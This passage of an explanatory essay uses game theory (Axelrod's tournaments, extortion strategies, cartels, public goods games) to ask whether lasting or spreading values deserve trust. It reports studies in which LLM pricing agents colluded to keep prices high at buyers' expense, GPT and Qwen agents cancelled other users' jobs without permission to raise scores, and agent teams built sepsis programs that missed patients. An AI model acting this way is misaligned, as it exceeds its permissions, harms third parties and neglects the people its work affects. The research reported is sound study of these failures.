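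Rehm then asked agents to vote on a law that would permanently remove one member so that the rest could live. Notes explaining the shortage had little effect on the votes, but notes about duty to the community had a large effect. Agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single sentence of framing. These sentences did more than help agents calculate, but an agent whose willingness to sacrifice itself depends so heavily on the last sentence it read has not acquired a value that anyone could rely on in the next situation.

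## Two players who meet again and again

John and the other vacationers faced a single decision about a hook, but people often deal with the same partners many times. Repetition gives them a reason to behave well even if they never ask what would happen if everyone misbehaved, because the person they cheat today can cheat them back tomorrow. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), used these payoffs:

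| | Tom cooperates | Tom defects |
|---|---|---|
| Maya cooperates | 3 each | Maya 0, Tom 5 |
| Maya defects | Maya 5, Tom 0 | 1 each |

Suppose Maya and Tom are farmers. Cooperating means helping with the other's harvest, and defecting means staying at home. If they will only ever do this once, Maya does better by defecting whatever Tom does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he helps her, and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. Tom can reason the same way, so they both stay at home and each get 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had helped.

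Now suppose they will be neighbours for years, with a continuation factor of δ from one harvest to the next. Both follow a rule of permanent retaliation, which means helping every year until the other fails to help, and never helping again after that. If Maya always cooperates, her total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If she defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

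Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, so Maya helps. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67, so she stays at home. She cares about Tom as much in both cases, and only the weight on future payoffs has changed.

Their help also depends on neither of them knowing which harvest will be the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to help in the final year. Helping the year before could not change that, so they would have no reason to help then either, and the same argument applies to every earlier year, back to the first harvest.

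### Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent retaliation is only one way to play, and Axelrod wanted to know which ways work well against a variety of opponents. He asked game theorists to send in computer programs to play the game against each other. Fourteen entered, and he added one that chose at random. Each match had 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each. Tit for tat, the simplest program, won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

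The top eight programs were all "nice", which Axelrod defined as never being the first to defect, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. These eight averaged at least 472 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Greedy programs did badly because they started cycles of retaliation. One called Joss played like tit for tat but slipped in an unprovoked defection about one time in ten. When it met tit for tat, each program answered the other's defections with its own, and after round 25 they both defected every time. Joss won the match by 241 points to 236, but each could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

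Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, in which each round had a small chance of being the last. There were 62 entries from six countries, and tit for tat won again. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It finished 24th in the second because some contestants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents, though none of those programs ranked near the top.

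The best evidence for trusting what lasts came from a simulation Axelrod ran afterwards. In each generation, programs became more or less common according to how well they scored. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak opponents. Then those opponents began to die out, and by the thousandth generation Harrington was extinct too. By then, Tit for tat was the most common program and was still growing faster than any other. Harrington had looked good in a single tournament, but the longer simulation showed that its success depended on having weak opponents to exploit.

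The result also depended on who entered. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) used the surviving code to recreate the contest and then added many other strategies. The original entries were especially favourable to tit for tat, which is hard to displace from first place as long as they make up most of its opponents. Winning twice against similar opponents is weaker evidence for a strategy than winning against two very different groups.

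### How people play for money

Real people also cooperate more when they expect to meet again, at least after some practice. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made more than 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, each pair had a fixed chance of playing another round, so the experimenters could set δ directly. When a match ended, the participants began a new one. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a match, for a game in which defecting is somewhat less tempting than it is for Maya and Tom.

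| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the first match, the chance of another round made little difference to how often people cooperated. By the fifteenth, people were about four times as likely to cooperate when another round was very likely as when it was very unlikely. Cooperation rose with experience among people who expected long matches, but those who expected short ones started out fairly cooperative and learned to defect. Both groups learned to do what earned them more, which was cooperation only when another round was likely enough.

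A long future does not guarantee cooperation. By the fifteenth match, 53% of people cooperated in the opening round of games where lasting cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 17% where it wasn't. One reason is that the threshold of 0.5 assumes Maya knows how Tom will play. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to follow permanent retaliation and to defect every time. At δ = 0.6, following permanent retaliation herself would bring her 7.5 if he does the same and 1.5 if he always defects, an average of 4.5. Always defecting would bring her 6.5 and 2.5, which also averages 4.5. She therefore needs a δ above 0.6 for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff. Among experienced players, 63% opened by cooperating in games that met this stricter condition, compared with 20% in the rest.

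### What else patience can support

A longer future makes good behaviour easier to sustain, but also a great deal of bad behaviour. According to the folk theorem, when δ is close enough to 1, any division of the gains can be an equilibrium if the game can produce it and each player gets more, on average, than they could secure without the other's cooperation. For Maya and Tom, that means more than 1 per round.

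Suppose Maya proposes that she and Tom help each other in odd years, and that only Tom helps in even years. If either ever breaks this arrangement, neither will help again. Under the arrangement, Maya averages 4 per year and Tom averages 1.5, which is barely better for him than no cooperation.

Tom is most tempted to break the arrangement in an odd year, when he could take Maya's help and give none. If δ is 0.9, keeping to the arrangement is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, to him, while breaking it is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so he keeps to it. If δ is 0.6, keeping to it is worth only about 4.7 and breaking it is worth 6.5, so he breaks it. This unfair bargain lasts only if δ is at least about 0.84, compared with 0.5 for the fair one.

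This is a problem for anyone who thinks that lasting longer is a sign of goodness. At δ = 0.6, the fair bargain can last and this unfair one can't, so lasting is some evidence of fairness. At δ = 0.9, both can last, so lasting is no longer evidence of fairness. The longer future gives Tom more to lose, which strengthens Maya's threat to end all cooperation.

The folk theorem shows only which bargains are possible, and patience alone doesn't determine which one people reach. They may be more likely to settle on a fair one, but if so, it is because they care about fairness or find an equal split easier to agree on.

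### Newcomers in the right order

Perhaps competition would remove the bad arrangements over a long enough time, as it removed Harrington. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any small group of newcomers with a different strategy does worse. This is a very hard test, and Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy passes it, except perhaps one that chooses some of its moves at random. They concluded that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves.

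A population that plays tit for tat can gradually become vulnerable to defectors. If δ is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. A newcomer who always cooperates also earns 30 with everyone, because nobody defects, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. A defector earns only 14 from a tit-for-tat player but 50 from an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population, the defector earns more than 30 on average and defection spreads. Similarly, people in a town that has had no burglaries for years may gradually stop locking their doors, which does no harm until a burglar arrives.

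*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that this weakness is general. When the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium allows a harmless strategy to spread and make a second, more disruptive strategy profitable. This also applies when everyone defects. People who defect first and then copy their partner do as well as the other defectors, so they can become more common by chance. At δ = 0.9, once they exceed about 10% of the population, cooperating for the first two rounds and then copying one's partner does better than always defecting.

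In García and van Veelen's later simulations, reported in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, populations of 512 and 1,024 players move from defection to cooperation and back again. Cooperation may still be common on average. But how long a strategy has lasted depends partly on which new strategies have happened to appear, and the ones that would displace it may not have appeared yet.

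Stability becomes possible again if players sometimes make mistakes, because mistakes reveal differences between strategies that otherwise behave alike. For example, an unconditional cooperator no longer does as well as someone who retaliates if partners occasionally defect by accident. But *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) finds that both a modified tit for tat and unconditional defection can then be stable. The best and the worst behaviour in the game can therefore both pass even this very demanding test.

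### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player can force an unequal split on the other without an explicit threat. A player using one of their "extortionate" strategies cooperates with a carefully chosen probability that depends only on the previous round. One of these strategies appears as ZDExtort2 in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*. With the payoffs used here, Maya would cooperate with probability 8/9 if both players cooperated last time, 1/2 if only she did, and 1/3 if only Tom did. If both defected, she would defect.

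Over a very long game, these rules guarantee that

Tom's average − 1 = ½ × (Maya's average − 1)

If Tom cooperates every time, Maya cooperates in three-quarters of the rounds and defects in the rest. She averages 3.5 and he averages 2.25. This is the most Tom can get, because his average rises only when hers rises twice as much. If he always defects to punish her, they both average 1. If Tom cares only about his own payoff, he will therefore learn to cooperate fully with Maya even though she is exploiting him.

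Press and Dyson concluded that such a strategy would dominate any opponent that adapts to maximize its own payoff. Adami and Hintze (2012) pointed out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that winning each match is not enough to take over a population. Extortioners who succeed become more common, so they meet each other more often. When two of them follow Maya's rules, they eventually both defect and never cooperate again.

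Generous strategies have the opposite strengths. Suppose a generous player's strategy guarantees that if she averages less than 3 per round, she falls short of 3 by twice as much as her partner does. She never scores more than her partner, but two generous players average 3 each. When a generous player meets Maya, their two guarantees together mean that Maya averages 2.33 and the generous player 1.67.

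If Maya, an extortioner, plays one generous opponent, she scores higher than her opponent. If she joins two generous players and everyone plays everyone else, all three average 2.33. With nine generous players, Maya still averages 2.33, but they average 2.85 because they mostly play each other. If one generous player instead joins nine extortioners, she averages 1.67 and they average 1.15. In any mixed group of more than three, the generous players average more than the extortioners.

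In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found this pattern across a much wider range of strategies. In all but the smallest populations, generous strategies of this kind resist replacement by others and can displace the uncooperative ones in Press and Dyson's class. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen reached a compatible result in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*. In large enough populations, extortioners are a temporary stage on the way to more cooperative behaviour, although that behaviour can itself be subverted. These results support the idea that values deserve more trust when they hold across more people, since exploitation that works well between two players does badly in a large population.

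But the results depend on who meets whom. Extortion fails because extortioners have to deal with each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) shows that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms that live inside it. Landlords who rent only to tenants, and never from other landlords, are in a similar position. Adami and Hintze also found that extortioners can be stable if they can recognize each other and so keep exploiting everyone else. Fewer generous strategies are stable as more people play a single game together, which is different from having more people in the population.

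Experiments with people give mixed results. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners beat every person they played but earned less than the generous players did. Many people refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though this cost them money, because it cost the extortioner more. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that when the game went on for long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer, more than half of the extortioners earned more than they would have from steady mutual cooperation. The longer relationship helped the extortioners here, since resistance gets expensive in a long game. People may also see less point in punishing a computer.

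### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Everyone affected by Maya and Tom's choices has been a player in the game, but cooperation can also harm people outside it. This happens in a price cartel, where a group of sellers keep prices high instead of competing. For two petrol stations on the same road, cooperating means charging the high price and defecting means undercutting the other station. Each owner would like to undercut once but holds back because the other would respond with months of low prices. The patience that lets farmers help each other with the harvest also lets the stations overcharge drivers.

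A market that economists often use to test pricing programs makes it possible to calculate who gains and who loses. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and up to 100 people buy in each round. If the firms compete in a single round, they both charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 each. If they both charge 1.92, as a monopolist who owned both firms would, they earn 33.7 each. A firm that undercuts this price as profitably as possible earns 41.2 for one round. Under permanent retaliation, the high price therefore lasts if

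δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.7) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.4

At the high price, the two firms together gain about 23 per round and the buyers lose about 39. Some buyers pay more, and about 21 buy nothing.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level in this market without being instructed to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for several rounds and then gradually returning to the high price. However, these programs need a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether any firm would use them.

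Large language models don't have those drawbacks. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in charge of prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent's top priority was to maximize its firm's long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

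How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on a few words in the agents' instructions. One set of instructions repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the 21 runs with that set, profits were close to a monopolist's, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. In another 21 runs, the instructions included the fact that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents in the first group could already state this fact when asked, so the wording changed how much it influenced their prices.

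Prices stayed high partly because of the threat of retaliation. The agents wrote plans for themselves after each round, and those that charged more wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. The same threat sustains cooperation between Maya and Tom, but it can't fully explain the agents' high prices, because prices also stayed high when agents were instructed to discount the future.

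In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report similar results with a much better model, GPT-5.2 using a high level of reasoning. Agents can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them, as firms that could sell several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Greater skill may make the problem worse, as it seems to among humans. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills started more price wars and earned less.

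Simulated duopolies are much simpler than real markets, where new competitors can enter and buyers can look for alternatives. But airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have started using generative AI to set prices, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, has too. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. The faster increase could have other causes, such as better estimates of what each customer will pay, so it isn't proof of collusion.

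Axelrod knew his theory covered cases like these. He noted that most corruption is cooperation that the participants welcome and everyone else doesn't want, and he suggested using the theory in reverse to prevent it. His most famous example of cooperation between enemies comes from the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers who faced the same opponents for long periods often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Most people are glad that those soldiers spared each other, but would be angry to learn that two petrol stations had reached a similar understanding. Both arrangements last because the same people expect to face each other again.

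A defender of robust values can fairly answer that a cartel holds up over time but not across people, since it stops looking acceptable once we count the buyers. That is a good reason to reject cartels, but it comes entirely from asking who else is affected. The calculation of δ leaves out the buyers' losses, so the threshold would be 0.4 whether the high price cost them 39 or 390 per round.

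## Cooperation in groups of four and groups of hundreds

If Maya doesn't help Tom with the harvest, Tom can refuse to help her next year, and nobody else suffers for it. Retaliation is a much clumsier tool in a larger group. Economists study such groups with the public goods game. In each round, every player has one coin and either keeps it or puts it in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the contents of the pot by k and divides them equally among all n players, including those who kept their coins. If c players contribute, each player gets

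kc / n, plus 1 for a player who kept the coin

With k = 2, everyone gets 2 if they all contribute and 1 if nobody does, whatever the group's size. But the return on a player's own coin shrinks as the group grows. In a group of 4, a player who contributes a coin gets back 2/4 = 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, the player gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, and loses about 0.97. The other players together gain 1.5 from each coin in the small group and 1.97 in the large one. Giving a coin is therefore worth a net 1 in either group to someone who counts everyone equally, themselves included, but a selfish player loses almost twice as much by giving in the large group.

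Some public goods give each person just as much when more people share them. If 64 people each write one encyclopedia entry, each can read all 64. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* describes earlier experiments by the same researchers, in which larger groups cooperated more when the benefit of full cooperation grew with the group, and less when it stayed the same. The pot with k = 2 is the harder case for cooperation.

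### Getting reciprocity started

In principle, the threat of retaliation can support cooperation in a group of any size. Suppose everyone follows permanent retaliation, so nobody contributes again after the first time somebody keeps a coin. A player who keeps a coin gets 3 − 2/n in that round and 1 in every later round, so contributing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (n − 2) / (2(n − 1))

This threshold is 0.33 in a group of 4 and 0.49 in a group of 64, and it stays below 0.5 in groups of any size. Large groups therefore need only a little more patience than small ones. The greater difficulty is that the rule works only if everyone in the group follows it.

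When some people follow this rule and the rest never contribute, a follower gains a lot in a group of followers but wastes the first coin in any other group. The last column of the table gives the share of the population that must already follow the rule for it to earn more than never contributing, if groups form at random and δ is 0.9.

| Players in a group | Return on one's own coin | Lowest δ that supports cooperation | Followers needed |
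|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.444 | 76% |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.492 | 97% |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.498 | 99% |

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, reached a similar result in 1988 with a more general model, in which players cooperate if enough of the others did so last time. Henrich and Boyd later summarized it as showing that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about 10 unless the members are close relatives, and that it is virtually impossible for reciprocity and kinship alone to produce cooperation in groups of 100 or 1,000. Cooperation starts more easily under a more tolerant rule because the group doesn't have to be unanimous. But if the rule tolerates five freeloaders, five people can keep their coins and still benefit from what everyone else contributes.

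Retaliation in a group also hurts the wrong people, as *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* points out. In a group of 64, a player who stops contributing to punish one freeloader takes 0.03 from the freeloader and from each of the 62 others. Mistakes also cause trouble. If each player accidentally keeps a coin 2% of the time, a group of 4 completes 92% of rounds without a mistake, but a group of 64 completes only 27%. *Reciprocity*, a survey of research on how people return favours, cites models in which an error rate of just 2% makes reciprocity unlikely to evolve in groups of four. It also cites experiments in which people trying to keep track of ten partners made errors more than 20% of the time.

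In the laboratory, however, large groups can cooperate about as well as small ones. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, found this in groups of up to 100 people, even though each person's own contribution brought back almost nothing. Small changes in that return had a strong effect, and Weimann and colleagues think cooperation depends on how clearly people can see its advantages. Other evidence is mixed. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* cites an analysis of games from 18 countries in which group size had no statistically significant effect, and according to *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, researchers still disagree about the effect after half a century.

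The experiments and the theory are partly about different things. Boyd and Richerson asked which strategies would spread over many generations, whereas laboratory volunteers bring habits they learned elsewhere, in societies with police, employers and gossip. To see the effects of selection, researchers have to let strategies compete for much longer.

### Strategies that spread by copying

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied strategies written by three small language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a computer program. Half the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and half asked for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each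 kind for each of three games, for a total of 9,216.

The games lasted 20 rounds, and players could see how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. The first was the public goods game with k = 2. In the second, the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and players who don't contribute also keep their coins. In the third, players harvest a shared resource lightly or heavily. Light harvesting lets it grow back, but if everyone harvests heavily in the first round, nothing is left.

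GPT's most typical Collective strategy for the public goods game contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed last time. Its most typical Selfish strategy keeps the coin in the first and last rounds, and contributes in between only after most of the others have done so for at least two rounds. If everyone uses the Selfish strategy, nobody contributes, because each player waits for others to contribute first.

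Willis and colleagues first mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT once the Collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when everyone was Selfish, because its Selfish strategies were more likely to start by contributing. In the collective risk game, groups with a Selfish majority did worse the larger they were.

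In the resource game, welfare was high at every group size when everyone used Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of 4, but in groups of 64 welfare was only 50% even when every player was Collective.

Willis and colleagues then let strategies spread through a population of 512 simulated users, each of whom had chosen a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user played four games and compared payoffs with one other user, chosen at random. The chance of copying that user's model and attitude was

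1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other user's payoff))

Payoffs here run from 0 to 1, so the chance is 50% when the two users do equally well and never rises above 73%. Occasional random changes kept every combination available. For each model, the table gives the percentage of users with Collective strategies, then the percentage with Selfish ones, after about 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

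| Game | Group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | All Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 13 / 24 | 17 / 27 | 9 / 9 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 1 / 8 | 2 / 16 | 8 / 65 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 6 / 31 | 4 / 13 | 9 / 38 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 7 / 80 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 7 / 1 | 43 / 41 | 6 / 2 | 56% | 91% |
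| Shared resource | 64 | 9 / 38 | 5 / 14 | 6 / 29 | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the welfare score is the share of coins that players contribute, so contributions fell from 65% in groups of 4 to 4% in groups of 64. The 23% score in the collective risk game is also poor, since a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%. Such a group scores above zero because the lowest score on the scale goes to a group that falls one contributor short and wastes 31 coins.

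The labels are an imperfect guide to welfare. In the resource game with groups of 4, 44% of users were Selfish, yet welfare was 91%. Nearly all of the Selfish users used Gemini, whose Selfish strategies preserve the resource in small groups.

Willis and colleagues think Collective strategies did better in groups of 4 because some groups happened to be made up entirely of Collective players, who then earned a lot and attracted imitators. If 40% of users are Collective, about one group of 4 in 39 will be like this, and practically no group of 64 will. But the results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which should have made lucky groupings matter less. A simpler reason may be that one player's coin often determines whether half of a group of 4 has contributed, and so whether the others carry on, but almost never does in a group of 64.

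Changing how strongly payoffs influenced copying altered the numbers, but larger groups were still at greater risk. Small groups also failed in *Draining the Energy Commons*, where groups of four agents ran down a shared electricity reserve once their demand exceeded its maximum refill rate. In both studies, the players couldn't talk to each other, single out a freeloader or agree on new rules, which are the first things most people would try.

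### One agent for everyone, or one each

AI agents that can message each other still have trouble cooperating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that worked for everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the highest value the budget allowed, while teams achieved 30% if the agents could send messages and 7% if they couldn't. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also had different jobs to do, so size may not explain the whole drop.

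The coordinator has two advantages over a team, which a second setting helps to separate: it considers everyone's requests, and it has all the information in one place. Four agents each wanted to get a correction into shared software before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all four. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 92%. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, teams reached about 97%, even without a leader. The agents were apparently willing to let a more important correction go first once they knew which one it was.

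Other fixes were just as simple. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients successfully 70.5% of the time, and 95.3% of the time when their instructions included a rule against giving an urgent patient anything but a same-day appointment. When agents placed group orders, they often paid before reading a message about what somebody wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders of Opus 5 teams with and without a system that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The teams respected the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% of reruns without it.

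But a higher total isn't always a sign of better values. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, which Opus 5 agents never did. Attempts with this behavior usually scored higher.

The people in these examples wanted different things, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents working on the same project. Either one Claude agent or a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500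 costs an average of $1,445.

Teams tended to sacrifice the patients' interests. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. It is therefore hard to predict how a team of identical agents will behave from how one of them behaves alone or how the team behaves on another task.

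Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when many people could deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. On average, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

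Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Giving one programmer that responsibility, along with the authority to change anyone's code, worked much better, although not equally well for every model. The most reliable remedy was to appoint this safety lead and have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. All the models came from Anthropic. Every team with a safety lead on these two tasks had nine members, so the study can't show whether a team of ninety would need more than one.

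This is a failure of behavioural generalization. The agent's concern for patients influenced its behaviour much less when it worked in a team than when it worked alone, and changing the job descriptions largely restored that influence.

### Fairness among strangers

People moved from bands of a few dozen to cities of millions, so some kinds of good behaviour must be able to survive that change. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran three economic games in 15 populations around the world, including hunter-gatherers and people in an American town. In the first game, a person divided a sum of money with an anonymous partner who had no say. In the second, the partner could give up money to punish a low offer, and in the third, an onlooker could.

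Offers were fairer in societies where people bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Members of world religions made fairer offers in some of the games but not all. People in larger communities were more willing to punish unfair offers.

This supports the idea that fairness towards strangers does well in large societies, but the evidence is correlational. Trading with strangers may teach people to be fair, or people who are already fair may find it easier to trade. Community size itself was linked to punishment, which solves one of the problems with reciprocity in large groups. A person who pays to punish one freeloader doesn't have to stop contributing, which would hurt the other 62 players.

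Larger societies may also change how people judge each other. In a village, everyone may know that the carpenter is honest about money but often late with his work. People in a city often have to judge others with much less information. *Generalized Morality Culturally Evolves as an Adaptive Heuristic in Large Social Networks* (Jackson, Halberstadt and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of the assumption that someone who is good in one respect is good in others. People with larger social networks were more likely to make this assumption, as were Hadza hunter-gatherers in East Africa who had more contact with the world outside their region. In a simulation and an experiment, the assumption helped to predict who would cooperate, particularly when people knew little about a partner. Over the past 200 years, English words for moral traits, such as "fair" and "loyal", have become more general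 in meaning.

These studies explain why a way of judging character might spread, but they don't show that generosity or honesty spreads. The assumption can be useful on average but unfair to individuals. It is one reason a single criminal conviction can ruin someone's reputation for everything else.

### Is the value at fault, or the institutions?

When a value fails in a large group, it helps to ask whether it would have worked if everyone had followed it. Gemini's Collective strategies for the shared resource did badly in groups of 64 even when every player used them. That counts against those strategies, but it may not count against the aim of looking after the group, since Claude and GPT wrote Collective strategies that achieved it. In the copying experiment, Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies also mostly lost out in groups of 64, because Selfish players earned more. This is a reason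 to doubt that people will keep following such strategies under those conditions, but not a reason to think that contributing was wrong.

Contributing would become the better choice if anyone who kept a coin had to pay a fine of one coin. Keeping the coin would then gain nothing, so even a return of 0.03 from contributing would be enough. The same fine works in a group of 4 or of 4 million. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* argues that people did something similar as their societies grew, by creating rules that let self-interested individuals keep cooperating. Reputation might also support some cooperation without fines. In one recent model, reputation alone could not sustain large-scale cooperation, but Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, object that people in the relevant stage of that model meet only members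 of their own group.

Someone has to collect the fines, and everyone would prefer to leave that to others. A defender of robust values could therefore argue that we should put more trust in values that survive with less enforcement, which is sensible when choosing between two equally good rules. But how much enforcement a rule needs depends mainly on how tempting it is to break. Every country has to enforce its taxes, while hardly anyone has to be forced to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, but this doesn't make paying taxes for hospitals a worse rule than the traffic rule.

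Enforcement can also keep a bad rule going. Suppose k is 0.5, so the pot loses half its value and, if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 0.5 instead of 1. A fine of one coin still makes contributing the better choice for each player, in a group of any size. Boyd and Richerson proved more generally in 1992 that punishment can stabilize cooperation in large groups, but also almost any other behaviour, including behaviour that benefits nobody.

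## A rule against stealing, within a group and between groups

In the early eighteenth century, many pirate crews had written rules that punished anyone who stole from a shipmate, though they lived by robbing other ships. The rule worked well on board, and it may have made them better robbers, since people who trust each other can divide a cargo without fighting over it. We have to look at how a crew treated other ships to see what was wrong with its values, because adding more members to the crew would not reveal it.

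Some rules might work between groups as well as inside them. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, argues that a rule against stealing helps both individuals and groups live together, and would help whole civilizations do so too. He thinks this is why very different civilizations could all work out that the rule is the natural one to agree on.

### Meeting a friend in Paris

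Critch builds on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but the phone network fails before they choose a place. Each wants to go where the other is most likely to go, and knows the other is thinking the same way. Many people would choose the Eiffel Tower, even if they like other places better. Game theorists call an answer that stands out like this a Schelling point.

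Now suppose ten strangers are trying to join the friends, and they can't talk to anyone either. Critch expects this to make people more confident in the Eiffel Tower as the meeting place, because a crowd's most common choice is easier to predict than one person's choice. People who are more confident are more willing to make the journey, which gives everyone else a better reason to go too.

Critch turns other questions into the same kind of puzzle. If Q is a multiple-choice question and P is a population, then S(P, Q) is the most common answer that members of P would give if

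- someone asked each of them separately, and
- they all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer.

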